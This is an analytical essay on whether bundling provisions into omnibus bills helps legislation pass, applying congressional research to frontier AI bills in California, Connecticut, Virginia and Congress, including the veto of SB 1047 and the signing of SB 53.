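Krutz chose an even chance as the starting point because the effects are largest there. An average bill had only a 16 percent chance. From there, his estimates imply a chance of about 43 percent for a bill with opponents in Congress and about 61 percent for one the president opposes.

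Two of his cases show how this works. In 1982 a program for developing airports had been stalled for two years, partly because five House committees and four Senate committees claimed jurisdiction over it. Senate leaders attached it to a popular tax bill. In the 1985–86 Congress, President Reagan threatened to veto several bills on child vaccination and Medicare but favored other health programs. Leaders combined the measures he opposed with those he favored, and Reagan signed the package despite major reservations.

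So leaders don't attach only measures that were already likely to pass. Bills with opponents would presumably have done worse than average alone, so the 70-point gap may understate how much attachment helped them. The gap may overstate the effect for bills backed by the majority party or the president, since many of those had good prospects anyway. Krutz also measured opposition crudely, as either present or absent, so a bill that one committee chair disliked counts the same as one that half the Senate would have filibustered.

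*Just How Unorthodox?* (Reynolds and Hanson, 2023) provides better evidence on the choice itself. It identifies 235 measures unrelated to spending that Congress added to omnibus spending laws from 2007 to 2016, and draws on interviews with ten people involved in such decisions, including party leaders' aides, committee staff and a sitting congressman. About 94 percent of the measures had already appeared as separate bills, usually more than once. Few had gone far through the formal process, but the interviewees described a good deal of informal vetting.

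Leaders rarely accepted an addition unless the committee responsible for the subject had approved it. The senior Democrat and the senior Republican on that subject in each chamber, known as the "four corners", also had to agree. Each of the four might insist on one large partisan item as a condition of a deal, and they then traded smaller items, most of them bipartisan. Leaders also asked whether an addition would gain votes for the whole package. One Senate leadership aide said that the measure should have been "well-known, well-studied" for a long time; a sponsor who came forward the day before the deal closed was too late.

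This seems different from the process Krutz describes, in which leaders use packages to get past opponents. The two accounts cover different decades and different kinds of package, and they may also describe different kinds of opposition. Reynolds and Hanson's interviewees complained that a handful of senators had begun filibustering public land bills, most of them minor. One such bill would have helped Louisiana homeowners who lacked clear title to their property because of a nineteenth-century surveying error. A few opponents can stop a bill like that even though all four corners may be willing to approve it. Packages seem to work best for measures with wide support that a few people can block.

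Reynolds and Hanson did not estimate how much attaching a measure to a larger bill improves its chances of passing, because no list exists of the measures that leaders considered and rejected. Without such a list, the size of the selection effect is unknown, and any figure for the benefit of bundling is a guess.

### Is it the breadth or the deadline?

Members have two reasons to vote for an omnibus spending bill. It covers enough subjects to give many of them something they want, and its core provisions keep the government open, so voting it down risks a shutdown.

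*Taming the Senate* (Hanson 2010) describes an episode from January 2004 that shows the power of the core most clearly. Senate Democrats, then in the minority, had won amendments on overtime pay and media ownership. Republican negotiators removed them while reconciling the House and Senate versions of a large spending package. The Democrats blocked the final vote with a filibuster. When Republican leaders called a second vote to end the filibuster, eleven Democrats switched sides and the motion passed 61 to 32. Their leader, Tom Daschle, explained that nobody wanted to be blamed for shutting down the government.

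The Democrats had enough votes to stop the package, and nothing in it had become more attractive between the two votes. But because of the deadline, rejecting it would now lead to a shutdown rather than leave current law in place. If a veto player would lose 10 points from a shutdown, the player will accept any package that loses them less than 10. The governor who vetoed the audit and liability bundle over a net loss of 1 point would have signed it as part of a budget the state urgently needed.

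A bill's breadth also affects whether it passes. *The Senate majority party manipulates the way that budgets are brought* (Hanson, 2014) studied the annual spending bills from 1975 to 2012, 39 percent of which ended up in omnibus packages. Hanson argues that packages attract a broad coalition by combining contested social programs with more popular spending such as defense. They also protect the majority from embarrassing amendments. Debating one package instead of a dozen separate bills cut the number of recorded votes on amendments to 29 percent of the usual level.

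Weak majorities, meaning those that were small, divided or ideologically far from the minority, were more likely to abandon separate spending bills. Because bundling is partly a response to difficult conditions, a simple comparison of bundled and separate spending bills could make bundling look less useful than it is. But spending bills are a poor test of whether bundling helps a bill pass at all. Congress has to fund the government in some form every year, so Hanson's evidence is mainly about how it approves the money.

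Some omnibus bills had no such deadline. Krutz contrasts the tariff act of 1930, a single measure that passed the House 222 to 153 and the Senate 44 to 42, with the omnibus trade act of 1988, which passed 376 to 45 and 85 to 11. Too much changed in those 58 years for the comparison to isolate the effect of bundling. Still, at most four of the 242 omnibus bills failed, so trade, crime and drug packages must usually have passed too, unless there were very few of them. A threatened shutdown is probably the most reliable way to give a package a widely supported core.

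Another reason for caution about the 98 percent is that Krutz used each bill's last version to decide whether it was long enough to count as omnibus. Packages grow as they advance, because sponsors want to attach their proposals to a bill that is going to pass. A package that leaders gave up on early might never have grown long enough, or attracted enough coverage, to enter his sample. This probably inflates the success rate, though it's hard to say by how much.

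### Do packages get around a veto?

Krutz argues that omnibus bills strengthen Congress against the president, who must accept some unwanted provisions to get the rest. He read the histories of 87 omnibus bills and 263 other major bills from 1979 to 1994 and judged which branch had dominated each one.

| Who dominated | Omnibus bills | Other major bills |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | 21% | 10% |
| Shared | 70% | 65% |
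| President | 9% | 26% |

The exception was Reagan's first two years, when he dominated five of 15 omnibus bills and used them to pass his economic program. Part of the overall difference arises because Krutz counted some bills that died by veto as cases of presidential dominance, and hardly any omnibus bills died. Still, the results fit the theory that bundling makes bills harder to veto.

Research on riders complicates this. *Veto Rhetoric and Legislative Riders* (Hassell and Kernell 2016) tracked a sample of 989 riders on annual spending bills from 1985 through 2008, some of which had drawn a veto threat. A threat raised the probability that Congress would remove a rider before final passage from 18 to 58 percent, according to Hassell and Kernell's summary, *Why President Trump may threaten vetoes on spending bills* (2016).

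The threats worked in the Senate and had little or no effect in the House. Hassell and Kernell argue that members of the president's party in Congress learn from a threat which provisions to fight, and that in the Senate even a minority can use the rules to fight them. Threats made it more likely that a spending bill would be filibustered, and that the Senate would fail to pass it separately and leave it for an omnibus package. Presidential opposition can therefore cause bundling, which may help explain why Krutz found so many opposed bills in packages.

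Presidents don't choose which riders to threaten at random, and they may save their threats for provisions that were already in trouble. Hassell and Kernell used statistical controls to compare similar riders, but controls can't remove that problem entirely. A later study by Guenther and Kernell, *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress*, covered every bill that drew a veto threat from 1985 to 2016 and similarly found that threats kept out about half of the provisions presidents targeted. As Kernell explains in *Veto Rhetoric*, these formal threats are usually counter-offers that specify changes that would allow the president to sign, which is roughly what Cameron's bargaining theory predicts.

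Krutz's 98 percent and Hassell and Kernell's 58 percent can both be right if they describe different stages of the process. The bills that Krutz counted as attached became law at the same rate as the packages, which suggests that he did not count provisions that leaders removed before the final vote. A measure still in the package at that vote is nearly certain to pass. Before then, a specific objection from the president more than triples the risk that it will be removed. But about 42 percent of threatened riders survived, and a stand-alone bill under the same threat might well have done worse.

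### What carries over to a frontier AI bill

Most of this research covers modest measures attached to large bills that were going to pass anyway. A comprehensive frontier AI bill lacks that advantage, because if it fails, the government stays open and AI developers continue under existing law. For such a bill, the 28 percent success rate of Krutz's unattached bills is probably a better starting estimate than the 98 percent rate of his packages. The bill could do better if it had core provisions that most members wanted.

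Party leaders would also be reluctant to attach a comprehensive AI bill to a spending package. In Krutz's data, prominence reduced a bill's chance of being attached more than any other factor. He argues that members tolerate packages only if the additions are fairly small, because they want to debate major changes and know what they are voting for. His example is President Clinton's plan to remake American health care. He writes that members "would go ballistic" if party leaders put it in a budget bill. Omnibus bills changed health policy a good deal over the years, but through many medium-sized provisions.

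Inattention partly protects those provisions. Asked in 1998 whether he knew what was in that year's spending package, Senator Robert Byrd replied, "Only God knows what's in this monstrosity." *Frankenstein's bills* (Kellogg, 2026) similarly argues that when a bill combines unrelated goals, voters notice the title and main provisions, while secondary ones often escape scrutiny. A requirement to report security incidents might go unnoticed in this way, but liability rules for the best-known AI companies would not.

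Leaders were much more likely to attach bills on subjects that many committees shared, which is encouraging for AI measures because AI concerns commerce, science, national security and the courts. Those committees would still have to approve the text, at least informally, if Reynolds and Hanson's account holds. Sponsors who want a place in a package therefore have reason to introduce a separate bill well in advance, even if they don't expect it to pass. But frontier AI is new and has had little time to become "well-known, well-studied." Measures on space, science and technology also made up only 14 of Krutz's 511 attachments, though his data end in 1994 and may be a poor guide to the subject's standing today.

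The congressional evidence thus favors combining the two routes by attaching narrow safety measures, one at a time, to broad bills with deadlines. Sponsors of AI measures have tried this with budget and defense bills. The evidence gives much less support to putting ten obligations into one AI bill to improve its chances of passing. There are also few suitable broad bills. A House committee aide told Reynolds and Hanson that the list was "short and shrinking" and that the annual defense authorization was arguably the only authorizing bill left on it.

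### Why states are different

None of these studies covers state legislatures, which have passed most American laws on frontier AI. Many state constitutions also restrict the methods that work in Congress.

Single-subject rules are meant to prevent legislators from combining unrelated proposals to win a majority, or slipping an unpopular provision into a popular bill. Many versions also require the bill's title to state the subject. Someone harmed by a law can ask a court to strike it down for breaking the rule, even if the legislature passed it overwhelmingly.

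Courts have never settled what a subject is, and *The Single Subject Rule*, an article in the Albany Law Review, calls the search for a clear and consistent definition a failure. Michigan's supreme court once observed that legislators could divide almost any statute into several bills. A judge can also define a subject broadly enough to include almost anything. "Artificial intelligence" might be one subject or a label for several, such as product safety, employment and public computing. Disputes under the rule have involved laws on firearms, abortion, immigration and the minimum wage, so drafters of a controversial bill can't count on a lenient reading.

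Michael Gilbert proposed a way to make the single-subject rule more predictable in *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process* (2006). He distinguishes a logroll, in which each part of a bill brings in votes that the bill needs, from a rider, which adds no support and passes only because the rest of the bill is popular. He would have courts strike down riders but uphold logrolls, since a logroll can make a majority better off. The trade between a safe harbor and a security standard would survive under this approach. But judges would have to work out who voted for what and why, and legislators have good reason to hide that.

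The rule therefore mainly threatens bills that mix frontier safety with unrelated subjects. New York's version doesn't cover most of those, because it applies only to private and local bills. The constitutions of Colorado and Illinois also limit appropriations bills to appropriations, so a sponsor there can't add AI rules to the budget, which would otherwise be the most useful vehicle.

Unlike presidents, governors in most states can also use an item veto to strike individual amounts from a spending bill and sign the rest. Congress gave President Clinton a limited version, but the Supreme Court struck it down in 1998. Krutz doubts that it would have restrained omnibus bills much, because it applied only to budget items, and the most controversial parts of a package are usually policy changes.

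The same limit applies to most governors. State constitutions generally let them veto an "item of appropriation", meaning a sum of money set aside for a purpose. A duty to audit an AI model sets aside no money, so it is not an item. The power developed because legislatures could fill a budget with projects the governor opposed, knowing that the governor could hardly veto the whole budget. Governors could more easily veto an ordinary policy bill, since the state could go on without it.

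Legislatures have tested the boundary by writing policy conditions into spending bills. *Gubernatorial Use of the Item Veto for Narrative Deletion* (Abney and Lauth, 2002) found that some governors had used the item veto against such text. This protected some of their power over the budget, though it did not necessarily reduce the amount of such text. Their success depended heavily on how the constitution worded the veto power. Washington State's veto is unusually broad and lets the governor strike whole sections of a policy bill.

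Elsewhere, a governor who likes nine obligations in a frontier AI bill and objects to the tenth can't sign only those nine. Illinois and Virginia allow the governor to send a bill back with proposed amendments, but the legislature must agree to them. In other states the governor has to negotiate before the bill passes, get legislators to promise to amend it later, or veto the whole bill.

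## Did breadth lead governors to block state AI bills?

Breadth probably mattered less to governors than how much a bill required and whether they had helped shape it. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a long bill, in 2024 and signed SB 53, by the same author, a year later. SB 53 was shorter, but it was also much milder and drew on advice Newsom had commissioned, and he never complained about the number of obligations in SB 1047. In 2026 Connecticut's governor signed an AI law that covers more subjects than either California bill.

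### How SB 1047 changed before the final vote

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The state Senate passed an early version 32 to 1.

By June, according to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis, the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training such a model, the bill required developers to protect it against theft, build a way to shut it down and write a safety plan. The plan had to give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Developers would also have had to assess the finished model before release and, from 2028,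 get a certificate from an accredited auditor. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have accredited the auditors, reviewed developers' yearly certifications and charged fees.

Some clauses had little to do with catastrophes. Developers and operators of large computing clusters would have had to publish uniform price lists, so that they couldn't quietly favor some customers. The bill also included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

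Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, thought such additions were hurting the bill. In a July letter to the Assembly's appropriations committee, Anthropic (2024) described a "safety core" in which developers have a safety plan, are honest about it and have an incentive to make it work. It attributed the broad opposition "in large part" to provisions outside that core. It asked legislators to delete the price lists, the Frontier Model Division and the rule that cluster operators must identify their customers. It also asked for a 15-day deadline for reporting safety incidents, instead of 72 hours, and tight limits on the state's power to sue before harm had occurred.

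Anthropic's proposal depended on keeping developers liable. Companies could choose their own precautions, but a developer whose poor safety plan contributed to a catastrophe would share responsibility for the damage.

Wiener accepted many of these requests in August. According to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written by a lawyer at one of the sponsoring groups, the amendments made these changes:

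- They deleted the Frontier Model Division, the price lists and the penalty of perjury for false certifications.
- They limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.
- They replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law.
- They permanently exempted anyone who spends less than $10 million on fine-tuning, or further training, of someone else's model.

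But the amendments also added some duties. Developers would have had to publish their safety plans and audit reports, with redactions, and auditors would have faced binding state rules. The final text also moved the first audits from 2028 to 2026. The bill had lost some peripheral clauses but still contained all ten obligations on the completeness list.

### Who still objected, and to what

If the peripheral clauses had caused most of the opposition, the opposition should have shrunk after August 15. Anthropic did soften its position. In its August letter to Newsom (2024), it judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. It still worried about the audit rules and the state attorney general's power to seek a court order before any harm had happened.

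Most other opponents did not change their position. OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on the same day as Anthropic's letter and said little about individual clauses. It argued that biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, which the federal government should regulate, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Wiener could not have met that objection by shortening the bill. Nidumolu reported for Reuters that Google and Meta had also expressed concerns. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) called the harms the bill addressed "entirely theoretical", and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) told Newsom that the requirements were premature and would duplicate federal work.

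The most detailed criticism came from Zoe Lofgren, then the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (2024). In a letter sent shortly before the August amendments, she argued that developers would stop releasing open models if they could be liable for what strangers did with them. She added that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off. The final text partly addresses this objection, since it required a shutdown capability only for copies that the developer controlled. She also thought the bill covered the wrong risks because it largely ignored misinformation, discrimination and job losses.

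Lofgren supported the bill's CalCompute and whistleblower protections, but her objections to the rest outweighed that support. She and several other House Democrats, including Ro Khanna and Anna Eshoo, later urged Newsom to veto the bill, Government Technology reported.

On the other side, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that it required no license or government permission to train a model.

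The Assembly passed the final bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate agreed 30 to 9 the next day, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia article. The Senate vote exceeded the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but the Assembly vote was six short of the 54 needed there.

### The veto

Newsom rarely comments on bills before they reach him, so legislators had to guess what he would accept. His clearest hint came in mid-September, when the bill was already on his desk. At a technology conference, he said he worried about a "chilling effect" on AI development, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About Chilling Effect of AI Bill* (2024). He also said there that he wanted to keep California's dominance in the industry.

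The official reasons were different. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill selected models. It covered those that took a great deal of money and computing power to train, whether or not anyone used them for something dangerous. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it would apply "stringent standards" to a large model's most basic functions, and he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing.

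Newsom did not say that the bill had too many parts or single out liability, audits or the shutdown requirement. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and said that the state might well have to act without Congress. Addressing his main objection would, if anything, have meant widening the bill's coverage, and addressing Lofgren's complaint about neglected harms would have meant adding subjects. Either change would have made the bill broader, at least on paper.

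Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, didn't believe Newsom's stated reason. He argued that Newsom would have been more likely to veto a bill that also regulated small models, and that one real motive may have been worry about the effect on industry. The conference remarks and the bill Newsom signed a year later support this view.

The veto message contains one piece of evidence for the incremental route. In the 30 days before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed over a dozen smaller AI bills, which he said were each aimed at "specific, known risks". However, he was contrasting those risks with the hypothetical ones in SB 1047, so he might also have vetoed a short bill about hypothetical risks.

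### SB 53, clause by clause

The table compares the final text of SB 1047 with SB 53 as enacted, whose full text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

| Matter | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Must show reasonable care to avoid critical harm; published with redactions | Published with redactions; the developer chooses the content and must follow it |
| Testing before release | Required, with records that let outsiders repeat the tests | Large developers publish summaries of the assessments they choose to do |
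| Audit | Every year, by an outside auditor | None; large developers say how far outsiders took part in assessments |
| Weight security | Reasonable protection before training starts | Large developers describe their practices |
| Shutdown capability | Required | None |
| Unreasonably risky models | No release | No rule |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
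| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors, unpaid advisers and officers | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Attorney general's remedies | Damages, court orders and penalties linked to training costs | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| Changing the definitions | A state agency could update computing thresholds by regulation | A state department makes recommendations to the legislature |
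| Cluster operators | Must identify large customers | No rule |
| CalCompute | A plan for a public cluster | A plan for a public cluster |

Almost all the dropped provisions would have let an auditor, a state agency or a court decide whether a developer's precautions were good enough. The main remaining provisions require developers to disclose their own precautions, follow them and report what goes wrong. The legislation therefore became narrower and less strict at the same time.

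SB 53 also has provisions that its predecessor lacked. If large developers assess the risks of using their frontier models internally, they must regularly send summaries of those assessments to the state. This matters because a company may run its strongest model for months before releasing it. The public can report safety incidents, and every year the state must publish anonymized summaries of incident and whistleblower reports.

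Other additions favored the industry. The law overrides rules on catastrophic AI risk that California's cities and counties adopted from 2025 onward. The state may also let a developer follow an equivalent federal incident-reporting standard instead of California's. These look like the kind of concessions that help an omnibus bill pass, though no published account shows that anyone traded votes for them.

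The table omits the most revealing comparison, the computing threshold, because the bills barely differ on it. SB 53 kept the threshold that SB 1047 started from and added a revenue test for its heaviest duties. It therefore focused even more narrowly on large developers, although Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 for focusing on large models. SB 53 was also less adaptable, since the state can change the threshold only by passing another law.

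Perhaps the objection was sincere but mattered less once the duties were lighter. A wrong threshold does more damage when it triggers audits and liability than when it triggers a report. Still, nobody could have predicted the content of SB 53 by taking the veto message literally.

### The expert report

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that leading experts would help the state develop AI safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The group became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computing dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice.

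Their final report came out in June 2025. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) quotes it at length. The report found growing evidence for some severe risks, including AI-assisted hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach and did not endorse any particular bill.

SB 53's supporters traced four of its parts to the report. The report recommended that developers be open about how they manage risk and about their assessments before release, and SB 53 requires them to publish frameworks and assessment summaries. The report also recommended a system that combined mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, which SB 53 sets up. Finally, it suggested broader whistleblower protection, because a dangerous act may not break any existing law.

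SB 53 was already a narrow bill, and it became narrower before it reached Newsom. Wiener did not follow every recommendation in the report, which called for a way to adapt the thresholds over time. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general update them by regulation, but the enacted law only asks the state's Department of Technology for yearly recommendations. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier proposals had also included third-party audits and a "kill switch".

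### Which positions changed

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, shortly before the final votes. It was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Anthropic (2025) praised the bill for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. SB 53 included nearly everything the company had asked for in July 2024, including the 15 days for incident reports. It left out only liability, which Anthropic had called the core of its own proposal.

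Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had opposed SB 1047 and later advised the Trump White House, also praised SB 53 for its "measure of legislative restraint", according to *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition*.

Business groups remained opposed. The Senate analysis lists eight opponents of SB 53, all business or trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, which had also opposed SB 1047. No AI developer is listed under its own name, but the associations represent many technology companies. The more than 40 supporters included the state's labor federation and the University of California. CalCompute may have helped attract their support, because the law reserves three seats on its planning group for labor organizations and gives the university preference as its host.

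SB 53 passed the Senate 37 to 0 in May 2025, before the Assembly added the provisions on safety frameworks and incident reports. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that the Senate approved the amended bill 29 to 8, almost the same as the 30 to 9 vote for SB 1047. In the Assembly, 59 members voted for SB 53, compared with 48 for SB 1047.

A bill with three of the ten obligations did no better in the final Senate vote than a bill with all ten. The drop from unanimity to 29 votes suggests that adding obligations reduces support, but the added obligations were also the ones that regulated developers most directly. The shorter bill did better in the Assembly. The legislature passed Wiener's bill in both years, though, and the outcomes differed because the governor signed only the shorter one.

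Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

### Four explanations for the different outcomes

Anthropic's letters are the best evidence that breadth hurt SB 1047. The company had read the bill closely and had no obvious reason to invent the point, although a shorter bill also served its interests. The August amendments removed several of the clauses it had blamed, yet OpenAI, the trade associations and the governor still opposed the amended bill. The peripheral clauses may have created opposition that continued after they were removed. Anthropic suspected something like this when it wrote that the bill's supporters had underrated the problem "until very late in the process".

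A governor also has no obvious reason to object to the number of obligations itself. Newsom signed SB 53, which still has several distinct parts.

Newsom may have vetoed SB 1047 because of one or two hard clauses rather than its breadth. News reports often described it as a liability bill, and liability fits his worry about a chilling effect better than most of the bill's other clauses do. A developer can budget for an audit but not for a lawsuit over a catastrophe. If liability was the only obstacle, a bill with the other nine obligations could have become law.

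Nobody tested whether one or two strict clauses were what blocked the bill, because SB 53 dropped liability along with audits, shutdown, the release ban and the security standard. The critics also disagreed about which clause was the problem. Lofgren objected to liability and kill switches, while Anthropic wanted liability and objected to enforcement before harm. Newsom named no clause. Removing any single item would probably have satisfied some opponents and disappointed others, so the explanation is stronger if it covers most of the strict clauses rather than one or two.

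Newsom asked for evidence in his veto message and appointed experts to gather it. SB 53 then cited their report in its findings, and Wiener said he had designed the bill to match the group's conclusions, according to KQED. The lack of evidence was the only one of Newsom's stated objections that SB 53 clearly answered. A second veto may also have been awkward, because Newsom would have had to explain why he was rejecting a bill based on his own experts' advice.

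But the report recommended transparency and Newsom got a transparency bill, so his response doesn't show whether he cared more about where a proposal came from or what it demanded. His reaction would have shown this if the experts had recommended strict liability. The working group may have changed his mind, but a governor chooses his own experts, so it may instead have given him a respectable way to sign the mild law he had wanted all along. The sequence also fits Cameron's account of veto bargaining.

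Federal politics had changed by the time Newsom signed SB 53. In August 2024, OpenAI could cite President Biden's executive order on AI and the federal AI Safety Institute as reasons for California to wait. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and that summer Congress came close to suspending state AI laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that when Newsom signed the bill, he called it a model for other states, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework".

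That reason wasn't quite new. His veto message had already said that a California-only approach might be warranted "especially absent federal action by Congress", and Anthropic had doubted in 2024 that Congress would act in time. Federal inaction became more obvious between the two bills, but it didn't change either argument much.

A change in industry practice may have mattered more. Anthropic complained in 2024 that some companies had still not adopted safety plans. By 2025, the legislature could describe published frameworks in SB 53's findings as an established practice among the major developers. Companies have less reason to fight a law that requires what they already do. But this helps explain only the mild parts of SB 1047, since audits and liability would still have been new.

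The third explanation has the most direct evidence. It is compatible with a broad version of the second, in which Newsom rejected strict rules generally, and that version fits the contents of the two bills. The first explanation is weaker than it looks, mostly because breadth fell at the same time as everything else. One veto and one signature by the same governor can't settle the question, so cases from other states are worth examining, even though they concern different kinds of AI law.

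### Connecticut: a broad law with the governor's help

State Senator James Maroney, a Democrat, aimed Connecticut's SB 2 mainly at "high-risk" AI systems rather than frontier safety. These systems included software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. Companies that built or used them would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The bill also dealt with deepfakes and job training.

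The state Senate passed one version in 2024 and another in 2025, but the House never voted on either. Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, opposed the bill in both years because he feared that a small state acting early would drive AI companies elsewhere. He never had to veto it, because House leaders were unwilling to spend time on a bill he seemed likely to reject. Veto-player theory predicts this when a governor's preferences are well known. A count of vetoes therefore misses some of the bills that governors block.

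In 2026 Maroney succeeded with a different bill, SB 5, now Public Act 26-15. It passed the House 131 to 17 and the Senate 32 to 4, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Connecticut Passes Bipartisan AI Regulation Bill* (2026). This time Lamont helped write it. His office's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026) describes the law as a joint effort by the governor, the attorney general and Maroney.

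The law is clearly an omnibus. Ropes & Gray's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law Covering Employment, Healthcare and Online Safety* (2026) lists separate duties covering hiring software, consumer chatbots, frontier developers, the labeling of AI-generated content and online platforms for minors. The law also pays for worker training and AI courses for small businesses. Frontier safety is a small part of it. Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026) describes whistleblower protections at frontier developers among many other provisions.

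Lamont probably didn't object to SB 2 because of its breadth, since he helped write SB 5, which is also broad. SB 5's central provisions are less strict. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, point out that its employment rules require disclosure but no risk assessments, and that the law does not address "algorithmic discrimination." Faegre Drinker reads the law more strictly and tells companies to prepare risk assessments and governance programs. Even on that reading, SB 5 does not include the duty that defined SB 2.

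Breadth may have helped here. Online protections for children and money for training are popular, and they gave legislators with no interest in hiring software a reason to vote yes. The title of Lamont's announcement listed youth protection first.

His fear of acting alone had also faded. By June 2026 states were increasingly regulating AI, although President Trump had warned them not to six months earlier, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026). Connecticut's story is therefore as ambiguous as California's, because in both states the bill became milder, the governor became involved and the politics changed before the governor signed.

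### Virginia: a veto of a single-subject bill

Virginia's HB 2094 resembled the core of Connecticut's SB 2, and it wasn't mainly about frontier safety either. It covered only one subject, but it would have required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care against discrimination, assess the systems' effects and tell people when such a system had made an important decision about them.

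Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025. He argued that its rigid framework would burden startups and small companies and drive away investment, and that existing laws already protected against discrimination. Like Newsom, he objected to rigidity in a fast-moving field, not to the number of provisions.

The Virginia case shows that a governor may still veto a bill with a narrow subject. It shows little else about bundling, because Youngkin is a Republican and Democrats controlled the legislature. They started further apart than Newsom and Wiener, who are both Democrats.

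### What five bills can support

| Bill | Subjects | Central demand | Governor's part before passage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | One, with many obligations | Reasonable care against catastrophe | Took no public position | Veto |
| California SB 53 | One, with fewer obligations | Disclosure and reporting | Commissioned the report it drew on | Law |
| Connecticut SB 2 | Several | Reasonable care against discrimination | Opposed it | No House vote in 2024 or 2025 |
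| Connecticut SB 5 | Many | Disclosure in hiring, safeguards for chatbots and minors | Helped to write it | Law |
| Virginia HB 2094 | One, with several obligations | Reasonable care against discrimination | No part in drafting it | Veto |

The number of subjects in a bill does not predict the outcome in this table. Of the two bills that became law, one covers a single subject and the other covers the most subjects in the table. These cases give legislators no reason to expect that a governor will sign a strict bill if they split it into shorter bills that are still strict.

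A bill's central demand does predict its outcome. All three failed bills would have imposed a general duty of reasonable care, which lets a court decide afterward whether a company did enough. Neither of the two successful bills rests on such a duty. The governor's involvement predicts the outcome equally well, and the two factors overlap so closely that five bills are too few to show which one mattered. They may not be separate causes, since a governor who helps draft a bill will usually leave out the duties he dislikes.

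A governor's involvement could also result from support for a bill rather than cause it, since governors are more willing to work on bills they already expect to sign. Lamont may have helped in 2026 only because he had decided to have an AI law that year. If so, a sponsor who persuades a hostile governor to join the drafting should not expect the same result.

The table also covers only bills that became famous, not those that failed in committee with little notice. If broad AI bills fail there more often, the table leaves out the main disadvantage of breadth. None of the three governors faced a frontier bill that was broad but mild, or one that imposed a single strict duty, and we would need such cases to tell whether breadth matters by itself.

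## What has bundling done to frontier AI bills in Congress?

Congress had not passed a frontier safety law by early December 2026, so its record shows only what happened to proposals when legislators joined or separated them, not which route succeeds. In 2025, Republican leaders tried twice to block state AI laws through must-pass bills and failed both times. In 2026, the sponsors of a 269-page AI draft cut it down to its frontier provisions within seven weeks. The change pleased several critics, but the bill had not become law.

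Much of the fighting was about preemption, a federal rule that displaces state law.

### Preemption on must-pass bills

The moratorium in the House's 2025 budget bill would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decision systems for ten years. It offered no federal safety rules in exchange. Congress was using budget reconciliation, which allows only provisions that affect federal spending or revenue. A plain ban on state laws would probably have failed that test. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition for receiving certain federal broadband money.

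Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, feared that the moratorium would override state protections for children and for musicians whose voices AI systems imitate. She agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions, then withdrew her support and proposed an amendment to delete the moratorium entirely. On July 1, 2025, the Senate adopted her amendment 99 to 1. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because the moratorium's supporters knew by then that they had lost, and even Cruz voted to delete it. The Senate passed the rest of the budget bill later that day, 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie.

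A must-pass bill protects a rider only if legislators have to accept or reject the whole package. Under reconciliation, senators can offer unlimited amendments before the final vote, and a simple majority can usually delete a provision. The moratorium therefore had to survive a vote of its own, much as a separate bill would. The close vote on the budget also weakened the moratorium's position, since leaders couldn't risk losing one more Republican over a rider.

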